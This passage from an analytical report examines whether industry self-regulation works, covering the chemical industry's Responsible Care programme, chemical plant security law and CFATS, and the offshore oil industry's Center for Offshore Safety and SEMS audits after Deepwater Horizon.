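When King and Lenox instead compared each firm with its own record over time, the difference was no longer significant. This method controls for fixed differences between firms, but it estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

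After the programme began, non-members' yearly cuts in total emissions also grew more than members' did, by about 11 percentage points after 1990 compared with about two. Members had not been cutting emissions noticeably faster before 1990, so a head start does not explain the gap. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to companies that stayed outside it.

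King and Lenox had reliable employee numbers only for 1996 and worked backwards using a ratio that plants report to show how their output has changed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found this ratio almost useless because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors tend to hide real effects, which could partly explain why some of the results were not significant.

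### Correcting for who joins

Differences between members and non-members that exist before anyone joins are harder to correct for. Adjusting for size and product is not enough, because managers know things about their plants that are not in any public register.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by relying on the fact that a parent company joins on behalf of all its plants. In their example, local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. Nothing about the Louisiana plant caused it to become a member, so its membership is closer to random, and comparing many such plants with others gives a fairer test of the programme.

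Economists call the outside influence an instrumental variable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pressure on a company's other plants makes a plant 20 percentage points more likely to belong to the programme, and that plants whose owners face this pressure pollute 3% more on average. If the pressure affects pollution at those plants only through membership, then membership raises pollution by about 3% ÷ 0.2 = 15%.

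This method does not work for a company with only one plant. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed and how common membership was in its branch of the industry.

Their final estimates, from 2013, cover 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution relative to plant size rose by almost as much, so larger output is probably not the explanation. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase from membership was equivalent to roughly four years of reductions.

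Members may have made less effort to cut pollution once the programme protected their reputations. But the estimated increase of a sixth depends on assuming that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another. If Dow's engineers applied what they learned in New Jersey to plants in Louisiana, pressure to clean up in New Jersey would affect pollution in Louisiana whether or not Dow joined. An earlier draft of the paper, with fewer plants, found no effect in most versions of the analysis and an increase in only some. It is therefore safer to conclude that Responsible Care did not reduce its members' toxic pollution than that it raised it by a sixth.

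### Fewer accidents

The same researchers found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Companies must report such accidents to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency.

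Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year for every 100 plants, against 1.12 at other companies' plants. But if companies with more dangerous plants were more likely to join, this difference reveals little about the programme's effect. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed something that influenced a company's decision to join without affecting its accidents, and they chose the share of its toxic releases that counted as hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required companies to control these pollutants tightly, so a company that released a lot of them could meet part of the programme's pollution code at no extra cost and had more reason to join. The share should have little effect on accidents, because the equipment that burns or absorbs such gases before they leave a chimney does little to stop a worker falling or a reactor exploding.

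They then estimated how many accidents members would have had without the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the study, give these yearly rates for every 100 members' plants:

| | Without the programme | With the programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Process accidents, or those involving breaches of rules related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
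| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

The evidence for the fall of 2.99, a reduction of 69%, is weak. A reduction that large would be a remarkable success for a programme without outside checks. The first two estimates are significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and the third is not significant. The predictions are also inconsistent, so at least one must be wrong. Without the programme, the model predicts 6.70 process or code-related accidents (second row) but only 4.31 accidents of any kind (first row), even though the first row includes every accident in the second.

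The main estimate also implies that members would have had almost four times as many accidents as other plants if they had not joined. This is possible because large and complicated plants are more likely to be members, but it is a lot to infer from one feature of a company's emissions.

A second method gave a smaller estimate. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members' plants with outside plants that had similar measurable characteristics, and found that members' plants had 0.66 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants. The members' actual rate was 1.59, so this is a reduction of roughly 30%. Matching cannot account for unrecorded differences, so if members' plants were more dangerous in unrecorded ways, the estimate would understate the benefit.

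Even the smaller estimate would be valuable. At $26 million of property damage per accident, the saving across 1,037 members' plants is

0.0066 × 1,037 × $26 million ≈ $180 million a year.

This may be too high, because an accident that kills a worker does not always destroy much equipment.

### Who pays for an accident

Responsible Care may have reduced accidents but not pollution because a company bears more of the cost of its own accidents than of its emissions. An explosion can wreck the plant, stop production and lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Toxic releases mainly affect people outside the plant, and many of the chemicals on the federal register had no legal limits. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran add that preventing accidents can be cheap, since closer attention from managers may be enough, whereas cutting pollution usually requires new equipment. They do not test this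 explanation.

Barnett and King's share-price data allow a partial test. They searched newspapers for accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and kept 92 that had killed or injured someone and did not coincide with other important company news. They measured how far each company's shares moved from their expected value over the following five days. An accident with an average number of injuries cost the company responsible about 1.4% of its market value, and a death cost it another 2.6%. Other companies in the same line of business lost about 0.15%, and another 0.83% if someone died.

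After a fatal accident, the company responsible lost about 4% of its value and each competitor lost about 1%. Companies therefore bear only part of the cost of their own accidents, since five competitors of the same size would together lose more than the company that caused the accident. The loss was also much smaller for large companies, which are the most likely to belong to Responsible Care. Barnett and King did not measure how investors respond to emissions, so their figures cover only the accident side of the comparison.

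Another difficulty with the explanation is that, if accidents are so expensive, a company should want to prevent them without joining a programme. Responsible Care could help only if managers had been overlooking precautions that were worth taking, which is plausible. The programme made chief executives sign yearly safety reports, required plants to audit themselves and brought executives together at regional meetings, where those from leading companies put pressure on the rest. Such reminders can work when a company would benefit from acting on them. They are less likely to persuade it to buy pollution equipment that will never pay for itself.

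The larger estimated fall in process accidents also fits, because fires and explosions destroy a company's own property. But the codes dealt directly with process safety, so one would expect a larger fall there anyway. That estimate is also the least believable of the three, and with only 304 accidents in the data, part of the contrast with pollution could be chance.

### Less harm to competitors

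Barnett and King mainly studied whether Responsible Care protected the rest of the industry from one company's accident. Their sample of 735 firms covers the years before Bhopal, the years between Bhopal and the start of the programme, and the programme's first 11 years.

Before Bhopal, a typical accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same industry by about 0.3%. After Bhopal, the loss rose to about 1.1%, presumably because investors came to see each accident as a sign of wider danger or tougher laws to come. Once Responsible Care began, the loss fell to almost nothing.

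The improvement arose because accidents at members' plants hurt other companies' share prices less than before. But when an accident happened at another company, members' share prices were no better protected than non-members'. Members therefore paid for a programme that benefited the whole industry, which gave companies an incentive to free ride.

Barnett and King think that openness made the difference. Members gave thousands of plant tours, spent millions of dollars on advertising and improved a national emergency centre that advises fire crews on chemicals, none of which required them to make their plants safer. After visiting an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had the same fears about it because he had seen how much testing and monitoring went on.

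The time since Bhopal did not account for the change, which is evidence against fading memories of the disaster as the explanation. A new safety law could have produced the change, because once a law has passed, investors have less reason to fear that an accident will lead to one. The analysis includes more than 30,000 share price movements, but they come from only 92 accidents, very few of them before Bhopal. The rise after Bhopal is therefore less certain than the fall that followed.

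In Canada, chemical companies' openness seems to have won over their neighbours more than the general public. Moffet and colleagues found wide agreement that the companies' relations with nearby communities had improved. But in a 1999 survey, Canadians thought the industry did at best a fair job of limiting the risks to health and the environment.

### Compulsory certification

The ACC replaced its voluntary reviews with mandatory third-party certification. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger say the old system ended in 2002, while Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, say certification became mandatory in 2005. The dates probably differ because the ACC announced the requirement before members had to meet it.

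Research may have encouraged the change. King and Lenox argued in 2000 that a programme like Responsible Care probably needed penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", and critics could cite their figures. But King and Lenox also reported that the programme was already moving towards outside verification, and that by 1998 industry leaders had publicly called its results disappointing.

Customers were also pressing for certification, and they were harder for chemical companies to ignore than an academic article. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would have to meet ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The ACC tried to persuade them that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Nash reports that Ford was sceptical of the programme's reviews and insisted on an independent auditor.

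Certification dealt with the most common criticism of the programme, but Vidovic and colleagues found no statistically detectable average effect on emissions. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with non-members before and after certification was required, again using instrumental variables to correct for who joins.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. They measured how members' record changed after certification became compulsory and subtracted the change at non-members' plants. For instance, if members' accident rate had fallen from 2% to 1.2% while non-members' fell from 1.5% to 1.1%, the estimated effect would have been a fall of 0.4 percentage points.

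Neither result rules out some benefit from certification. Serious accidents are so rare that a study of this size could miss a modest improvement. But auditors certifying a management system mainly check that the company has procedures and follows them. If the codes still let each company choose its own targets, a plant could pass the audit without reducing its pollution.

The accident result is also compatible with Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's findings. In a study that ended in 2001, they tested whether joining the programme made plants safer, while Li and colleagues tested whether compulsory audits made members even safer. If executives' attention had already prevented the most easily avoided accidents, the auditors would have had less left to improve.

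## Responsible Care and the law on chemical plant security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress began to consider whether chemical plants needed protection from terrorists as well as from accidents. Responsible Care then had six codes, none of which dealt mainly with security. Over the next five years the ACC opposed a strict bill, wrote its own security code and asked Congress for a different kind of law.

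### The first bill

In the autumn of 2001 Jon Corzine, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, introduced the Chemical Security Act. Under his bill, the EPA would identify the most dangerous combinations of chemicals and plants. Owners' duties would cover equipment and raw materials as well as guards and fences. The idea behind the duties on equipment and raw materials is called inherently safer technology. A fence may keep an intruder away from a tank of chlorine gas, but a plant that has switched to a less toxic chemical has no chlorine for him to release.

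Frederick Webber, the ACC's president, gave the industry's answer that November in *Statement of Frederick L. Webber*. He said the ACC shared the bill's aim, and he described Responsible Care's codes and more than a dozen existing laws. He objected that the bill duplicated rules on transport and accidental releases, might make an owner criminally responsible for a terrorist's attack, and could make information about plants' weaknesses public. He wanted the new Office of Homeland Security, not the EPA, to take charge of plant security.

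He opposed the duties on equipment and raw materials on more technical grounds, arguing that a change that reduces one danger can increase another. Systems that capture vapour, for example, reduce air pollution but make fires and explosions more likely. He added that chemical processes vary so much that the EPA had once concluded it could not understand them all. He also warned against sudden restrictions. Railways had briefly stopped carrying chlorine in October, although nearly all modern water purification plants use chlorine-based disinfectants and many keep only a few days' supply.

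These are good reasons to let a plant's engineers decide how to make it safer, but weaker ones for excusing the company from studying the alternatives and explaining its choice.

### The ACC's security code

When Webber testified, the ACC had published security guidelines, but companies were free to ignore them. Its board began work on a compulsory code in January 2002 and adopted it in June. Martin Durbin, an ACC managing director, described the code to a Senate committee in *Chemical Facility Security* (2005). Each member had to sort its sites into four tiers by risk, assess their weaknesses by an approved method, and make improvements in proportion to the risk, "taking into account inherently safer approaches". Outsiders trusted by the local community, such as firefighters or police, then had to confirm that the physical improvements were in place.

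The security code's outside check made it stricter than the rest of Responsible Care, which did not yet require outside certification. In October 2002 the programme's head, Terry Yosie, cited the code when the Duke Chronicle asked him about Lenox's finding that members were slow to cut pollution. The check was narrow, though. For example, a police officer could confirm that a company had built its planned fence, but the code did not require the officer to judge whether a fence was enough.

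By July 2005 ACC members had assessed all 2,040 of their sites. Durbin said they had spent more than $2 billion on security since the attacks, or about $1 million a site. GAO had recently visited ten chemical plants, and the companies themselves reported significant progress under the code at all ten. Another witness told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that reporters had found lax or non-existent security at many plants, including several that belonged to Responsible Care. Neither the visits nor the reporters' findings show whether members were better protected than other companies.

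### The plants outside the ACC

The code's clearest weakness was its limited reach. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2003) reported that about 15,000 American sites held large amounts of the most hazardous chemicals, and that ACC members owned or operated only about 1,000 of them, or 7%. The ACC's members made most of the country's basic chemicals, but waterworks, refineries, farm suppliers and food processors with ammonia refrigeration also stored dangerous ones. A trade association for makers of speciality chemicals also required its members to follow the code. One was ISOCHEM, a New York company with 93 employees.

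A worst-case release of toxic gas could put more than a million people at risk at each of 123 sites, and at least 10,000 people at each of about 3,000 sites. Even if all 1,000 of the ACC's hazardous sites were among those 3,000, about 2,000 others belonged to companies outside the ACC.

GAO praised the industry's voluntary work but concluded that the extent of security across all these sites was unknown because no agency tracked it. GAO itself relied partly on the ACC for access to plants. It gave the ACC a list of 27 plants, and the ACC found eight willing to host a visit. GAO visited six of those and one other that it had contacted itself.

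No federal law explicitly required chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. The EPA thought it might be able to use its powers under the Clean Air Act to require this, but it feared that companies would sue. GAO recommended a new law. It later noted that in October 2002, four months after the ACC adopted its code, the heads of homeland security and the EPA had also said that voluntary efforts alone were not enough.

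Corzine's bill was still pending when the ACC adopted the code. The Senate's environment committee approved it unanimously in July 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it.

### Why the ACC asked for a law

By March 2003 the ACC had "led the charge" against Corzine's bill, according to EHS Today's *Government Has Failed to Assess Terrorist Threat to Chemical Plants*. But it was also urging Congress to require every chemical facility to assess its weaknesses and to give the Department of Homeland Security strong enforcement powers. Government Executive's *New controls on chemical plant security sought* (2003) reported that the industry had so far "successfully fought" attempts at mandatory legislation, and that the administration had let it pursue voluntary measures instead.

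The ACC may have objected only to the kind of law Corzine proposed. But endorsing a law in principle carried little risk for the ACC while no bill it disliked was about to pass.

The ACC's members had a reason to want rules for other companies. A government official estimated that about 20% of high-risk plants had not taken security steps comparable to the ACC's. A member that had spent $1 million on a site might be competing with a company that had spent nothing, and the ACC could not discipline a company that had never joined. The ACC wanted the same rules for all companies, according to ISHN's *Chemical manufacturers call for tougher security steps* (2005). It also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws. That motive is less reassuring, because a company can prefer one federal law just for being milder than the state laws.

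Durbin asked Congress to let the department give members credit for what they had already done under the code. The Coast Guard had set a precedent by accepting the code as an alternative way to comply with a 2002 port security law, which covered about 240 chemical plants. Maryland had also passed a law that mirrored the code. In these cases the code helped government write or apply rules. Denicolò makes a similar argument that companies that exceed the legal standard can show that stricter rules are practicable.

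By the summer of 2005 both sides largely accepted that the federal government should regulate plant security. They still disagreed about whether it should require inherently safer technology, according to EHS Today's *At Senate Hearing, Chemical Industry Supports Security Rules*.

### What CFATS required and what it left out

Congress authorised a federal programme in 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in 2007 as the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). Sites that held listed chemicals above certain amounts had to report them. The department then decided which sites were at high risk, and their owners had to write security plans that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access, computer systems and background checks. Federal inspectors were to visit every two years and could order a company to fix any failure to comply, according to GAO's *Chemical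 Security*, published in September 2026.

The standards set the result a plant had to achieve and let its owner choose the means. The 2006 law barred the department from rejecting a plan for lacking a particular measure, so the department could not require a safer chemical. The law also exempted public waterworks and left plants covered by the port security law to the Coast Guard.

| | Corzine's bill | The ACC's code | CFATS |
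|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Sites the EPA considered high priority | ACC members, with about 1,000 of 15,000 hazardous sites | About 3,200 high-risk sites out of 45,000 |
| Safer processes | Duties on equipment and raw materials | Members had to take them into account | No duty to adopt them |
| Who checked | The EPA | Trusted local outsiders | Federal inspectors |

CFATS encouraged safer processes indirectly. A site could leave the programme by reducing its stock of dangerous chemicals, so a company might avoid the cost of a security plan by using less of them. But a company could instead keep its chemicals and add physical security, such as a higher fence.

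### The lapse of 2023

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran CFATS within the Department of Homeland Security, and Congress had to keep renewing the programme. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to do so, according to CISA's *Can We Afford the Risk*. In the Senate, one Republican, Rand Paul of Kentucky, blocked the bill, and CFATS expired at the end of 27 July. According to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards' expiry means rules will not be enforced*, Paul objected that the rules favoured big businesses that could afford compliance officers and duplicated other agencies' work. He also argued that insurance had dealt with such risks before the government became involved, according to ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024).

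The ACC said "The Senate failed us" and again warned of a patchwork of state and federal rules, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. That November it paid for an article, *Congress must act on chemical security before terrorists do* (2023), that argued for the programme's return.

When CFATS lapsed, chemical companies lost the ability to have workers and unescorted visitors checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. Companies cannot search the list themselves, and no trade association could replace the service. By then, the government had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the list. The service cost CISA about $500,000 a year over roughly eight years, or some $300,000 for each person identified. Industry representatives told GAO that losing it was their greatest security problem since the lapse.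 *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests wider access to government vetting for AI developers too.

The inspections also stopped. CISA had made about 160 a month, and inspectors had found security gaps in more than a third of them, according to HSToday's *CFATS Expiration*. CISA says CFATS had improved security at high-risk sites by nearly 60% on average, but the agency was assessing its own programme.

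Researchers could have used the lapse of CFATS to study how well plants protect themselves under the industry's code alone, by comparing ACC members, who still had to follow the code, with companies that did not. But CISA lost its power to collect the data, and it no longer keeps its old inspection records in a form that GAO could use. By June 2026, CISA had not assessed the effects of ending CFATS. Its active chemical security staff had fallen from 214 in 2024 to 52 a year later.

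Renewal became less likely in January 2025, when Paul took over as chair of the Senate committee responsible for the programme. Patrick Coyle, who writes about chemical security, declared the programme dead in *CFATS is Dead*, though he noted that other federal security rules still applied to some chemical sites. In September 2026 GAO recommended that CISA find a way to vet workers at companies that volunteered. The department did not agree, and pointed out that it no longer had the legal framework under which CFATS had operated. The ACC's code, which the association updated in 2021, is still in force.

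### What would prove pre-emption

On one reading of this history, the ACC used its code to delay a law and then to narrow it. On another, the code protected plants while Congress argued, and members wanted rules for their competitors because they had spent money on the code themselves.

The ACC's reaction to the lapse of CFATS in 2023 counts against the simplest version of the first reading, that it wrote the code to avoid federal rules altogether. If it had, it should have welcomed the lapse, which left its members with the code and without CFATS. But by then its members had already paid to comply with CFATS, which let them choose their own security measures, so their support for it does not show that they would have accepted Corzine's bill in 2001. They may also have had a commercial motive, if Paul is right that large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

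Proving that the code held off a law would require evidence from timing, lobbying records and changes in the text of bills.

The timing suggests that the code may have helped delay regulation. The ACC's board began work on it about two months after Webber testified against a live bill, and more than five years passed before CFATS began. But the Senate committee approved Corzine's bill after the ACC had adopted the code, and the officials responsible for chemical plant security soon said that voluntary measures were not enough. The code's limited reach may explain why it did not satisfy them. In survey experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, voluntary schemes lowered support for regulation most when every company joined, and the ACC's members had only 7% of the hazardous sites.

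Evidence that the code affected the bill would need to show that someone with power over the bill changed course because of it. Webber's testimony establishes that the ACC cited Responsible Care while opposing the bill, and press reports credit the industry with stopping mandatory rules, but neither shows that the code was the reason. The ACC could have lobbied just as hard without the code, and Webber's objections to the bill did not depend on it. Federal lobbying reports would not show the code's effect either, since they list the bills an organisation worked on and what it spent, but not the arguments it made. A letter or memo in which a senator gave the code as his reason for dropping the bill would be much better evidence.

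Before CFATS existed, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security relied on voluntary measures mainly because it had little authority to do anything else. This reliance does not prove that the measures replaced a law. Without a law, the department had to depend on the industry's code, whether or not the code had helped to prevent one.

The strongest support for the claim that the industry narrowed the law is the law's text. CFATS imposed none of the duties on equipment and raw materials that Webber had objected to, and it set the kind of standards Durbin had asked for, which varied with risk and let companies choose how to meet them. But Durbin was endorsing principles that Robert Stephan, a senior homeland security official, had already put to Congress. Stephan thought that rigid rules might help terrorists by making every plant's defences predictable. The department might therefore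 have written much the same programme without any pressure from the ACC. Separating the two influences would require comparing successive drafts of the bills with dated letters and proposals from each side.

The ACC probably helped to narrow the law, but this evidence does not prove that the code contributed to that or caused the delay. The code's benefit to members' plants is hard to measure, but they had all assessed their weaknesses by July 2005, about two years before CFATS began. If the code did help to postpone the law, people who lived near the other 14,000 sites bore most of the added risk.

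## The Center for Offshore Safety after Deepwater Horizon

In 1991 the US government was considering whether to require offshore oil companies to run formal safety-management programmes. API asked the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), to hold back the rule while the industry wrote its own standard. API published that standard, Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), in 1993, and compliance was voluntary until 2010.

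RP 75 describes what is now called a safety and environmental management system (SEMS). Under a SEMS, a company must identify the dangers of its own operations, write procedures to control them, train its workers and check that they follow the procedures. For example, before a crew swaps a pump for a different model, someone must assess how the change could affect safety, and a manager must approve the change. Conventional safety rules instead specify which equipment to install and how to test it.

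Britain adopted a similar approach after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The MMS took up the idea again in 2006, and in 2009 it proposed to make four of RP 75's 13 elements compulsory: hazard analysis, management of change, operating procedures and the upkeep of critical equipment. It chose these because many offshore accidents had involved poor awareness of risk and poor discipline, according to a history by the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE, 2024), which took over offshore safety in 2011. *Changing Business as Usual*, from the oil spill commission that also studied INPO, reports that API led the opposition to a compulsory SEMS for years. Many companies in the Gulf of Mexico already used such systems on their rigs in the North Sea and Canada.

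API asked for a delay and offered a standard in place of a rule, and no rule came for 19 years. This is stronger evidence that an industry pre-empted rules than the history of chemical plant security offers. The request may not have been the only cause, since the MMS also collected the government's revenue from offshore drilling and had its own reasons not to slow it. The voluntary standard was a poor substitute in the meantime. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) notes that companies had not fully embraced it.

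### The blowout

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, were closing off BP's Macondo well so that the rig could leave. The cement that should have kept oil and gas out of the well failed. Halliburton, a contractor, had supplied it even though the mixture had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. The crew missed signs that oil and gas were rising, and did not divert them away from the rig when they reached it. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to seal the well in an emergency, also failed. The rig exploded, killing 11 men, nine of whom worked for its owner, Transocean. An estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped, according to BSEE's *Aggregated Data of OCS Oil and Gas Industry Activities* (2025).

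### The case for an INPO for oil

The oil spill commission, which reported in January 2011, found safety problems across the offshore industry as well as at BP. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery had killed 15 people in 2005, and one of its Alaskan pipelines had leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil the following year. But Transocean and Halliburton, which worked for oil companies all over the world, had also made serious mistakes. Operators in the Gulf had lost control of wells 79 times between 1996 and 2009. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. The commission concluded that company culture and regulation mattered more than the inherent danger of the job.

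Federal rules did not meaningfully regulate well cementing, cement testing, or the pressure test that shows whether a well is sealed. The commission wanted a stronger regulator to fill these gaps, but it doubted that government inspectors would ever know as much as the engineers they inspected, because oil companies pay so much more. So it also proposed an industry safety institute to work alongside the regulator, as INPO does in nuclear power.

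The commission did not think an institute could replace the regulator. It cited the electric utilities, which had opposed rules on toxic ash from coal-fired power stations and offered a voluntary action plan instead. The EPA held off on regulating, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

Under the proposal, the institute's staff would audit companies with the help of experts on loan from other companies. They would start with the most dangerous operations, such as drilling in very deep water, because there were too many sites to cover at once. Companies might have to report their audit scores to their boards and insurers. The government could make membership a condition of drilling, because it manages the offshore oil on the public's behalf and sets the terms on which companies may extract it.

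The commission insisted that the institute be separate from API for two reasons. First, API regularly lobbied against new safety rules, so it could not persuade the public that it was policing its members. Second, API writes standards by consensus, and industry officials told the commission that its safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every operator could already manage. The government had long copied API's standards into its regulations, so weak standards also weakened the regulations.

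### Why oil would be harder

The commission expected several differences between the two industries to cause trouble. The offshore industry was much less uniform than nuclear power, ranging from global oil companies to small independents, and its drilling rigs moved from well to well. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the commission that companies could learn from INPO's principles, but that their technologies and locations kept changing. An evaluator who knew one company's rig might therefore be less useful on another's.

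An institute that admitted only oil companies would miss many of the people whose mistakes cause accidents, because no oil company does all of its own drilling. At Macondo, BP had overall responsibility, but Transocean ran the rig and Halliburton cemented the well.

Trade secrets were another obstacle, because an oil company's equipment and geological knowledge may be worth a great deal to a rival, whereas utilities rarely compete over reactor technology. Michael Bromwich, who then led the federal offshore regulator, warned that companies might not want competitors' staff inspecting their facilities. Executives also feared that a joint effort to enforce safety could expose them to antitrust claims, and the commission thought they would need assurances on this.

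The deepest difference is probably that nuclear companies must help pay for a serious accident at a competitor's plant, while oil companies have no such duty. After a spill, the companies responsible owed the full cost of the clean-up, but a 1990 law capped most of their liability for other damages at $75 million unless they had been grossly negligent or broken a safety rule. Congress considered raising the cap to as much as $10 billion, but small companies said they could not afford the insurance, and Congress had not raised it by the end of 2010.

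Competitors did suffer from BP's accident in other ways. The government suspended deepwater drilling, and insurance premiums for deepwater rigs rose by up to 50%, according to early reports. These losses gave companies a shared interest in preventing another blowout. But the losses affected careful and careless companies alike, whereas the nuclear industry's own insurer charges less for a plant with a good INPO grade. The commission mentioned proposals for mutual insurance funds, which might have given an oil institute influence like INPO's, but it said nobody knew how well the funds would work.

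### Inside API after all

The American Petroleum Institute (API) responded that its technical work was already separate from its lobbying. The industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 within the part of API that writes standards.

The National Academies partly defend this choice. They acknowledge that COS lacks the full independence the commission had wanted, but point out that API keeps its technical work organisationally separate from its advocacy. COS also avoided the cost of setting up its own administration and could spend more of its money on safety.

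Separate departments may stop a lobbyist from rewriting a safety document. They do less to address the commission's other objection, that a body run by consensus tends to settle on what most members already do, because this would happen even if API had no lobbyists.

COS also lacks the power over membership that the commission had in mind. In 2016 an earlier National Academies committee recommended that companies should have to belong to COS to operate in federal waters, but the government never required it, so membership remains voluntary. COS has instead tried to attract companies by cutting its annual fee from a significant sum to a nominal one. This brought in smaller companies, some of which are now active on its committees.

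### From the audit to the certificate

Unlike INPO, which inspects its members itself, COS wrote requirements for outside auditors and set up a system to accredit them. Its documents cover the auditors' qualifications and training, how they should conduct an audit and how an accrediting body should assess them.

An operator, the company in charge of a well or platform, must have its SEMS audited within two years of starting work and every three years after that. The current rule, in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, the official online text of federal regulations, sets out the steps:

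1. The operator hires an accredited audit firm and sends the regulator a plan at least 30 days before the audit. The regulator may change the list of facilities that the auditors will visit.
2. The audit team checks all 17 elements of the SEMS, from hazard analysis to workers' authority to stop a dangerous job. Its leader must have no ties to the operator, but other members may be the operator's own employees.
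3. Within 60 days of the audit, the operator sends the regulator the team's report and a plan to correct any deficiencies, with the name of the person responsible for each.
4. The regulator may reject the plan, check that the operator has carried it out, or order another audit at the operator's expense.

COS also issues certificates to companies whose systems pass. An advertisement in Offshore Engineer (2024) presents the certificates as proof of a company's commitment to safety. The law requires the audit but not the certificate, and an operator does not have to belong to COS.

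The audits differ from INPO's evaluations in several ways.

| | INPO's evaluation | SEMS audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | INPO's staff and peers from other utilities | An outside firm, sometimes joined by the operator's staff |
| How often | About every two years at every plant | Every three years, at some of a company's facilities |
| Result | A grade from 1 to 5 and areas to improve | A list of deficiencies and a plan to correct them |
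| What the regulator receives | Inspectors may read the evaluation but not keep it | The full report and the plan |
| Main pressure on the company | Other chief executives, the insurer and the NRC | The regulator's penalties |

A SEMS audit gives the government more information than an INPO evaluation does. The offshore regulator receives every audit report and can act on it directly, which the NRC cannot do. But INPO's teams watch a plant at work, while a SEMS audit mainly tests whether a company has a working management system. Chief executives also do not have to explain a bad SEMS audit to their competitors.

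Experts disagreed about whether outsiders should do the audits. In 2012 a National Academies committee preferred trained auditors from the operator's own staff, as long as they did not work at the facility under review, because it thought companies would take their own employees' findings more seriously. BSEE chose outside firms, presumably because the public would trust them more. The operator still pays these firms, and accreditation does not remove that conflict of interest.

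### How an industry standard becomes law

The first SEMS rule came in October 2010, six months after the blowout, and made all 13 elements of RP 75 compulsory. A second rule, in April 2013, added four more, including workers' authority to stop dangerous work and a way to report unsafe conditions. From June 2015 it also required operators to use accredited auditors.

Both rules use incorporation by reference, in which the regulator names a particular edition of a private document in its regulations and that edition then has the force of law. The SEMS rule does this with RP 75 and three COS documents. COS had written its documents for its own members and for deepwater operations, so under the rule "deepwater" means any depth and "COS member company" means any operator. Where the documents mention COS as the body that accredits auditors, the rule substitutes any body the regulator approves.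 The rule prevails wherever the documents conflict with it.

A private safety scheme thus gained the backing of government enforcement. An operator with an inadequate SEMS can receive a formal violation notice or a fine, and in the worst case lose the right to operate offshore. COS could not impose these penalties itself, and a company that leaves COS must still undergo the audit.

The regulator, BSEE, defends the practice on grounds of expertise and efficiency. A federal law directs agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies. In June 2026, BSEE's rule *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* added 23 such standards and updated 40 more. BSEE called the standards "invaluable" because they spare it from writing more detailed regulations. Its staff help review them and can ask for a new one after an accident. BSEE also expected the June rule to cost companies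 nothing extra, because they already used the standards.

That last point also illustrates the commission's complaint. If a standard costs nothing because everyone already meets it, making it law may make a few stragglers comply but will not push the rest to improve. This matters little for most of the June rule, since only nine of the 63 standards concern safety and the others mainly deal with measuring oil and gas. It matters much more for RP 75, the basis of the whole SEMS programme.

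With RP 75, though, the law has fallen behind the industry's own standard. API published a fourth edition in December 2019 that puts more emphasis on managing risk and on how people behave at work. BSEE thought this edition would close gaps in its own rule, but a new edition becomes binding only when the regulator adopts it through a new rule. Auditors therefore kept checking companies against the third edition, from 2004, and the rule in force in August 2026 still cited RP 75 by the older edition's title. This is a different problem from the one the commission had feared, which was that API's weak standards would produce weak regulations.

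### What the audits found

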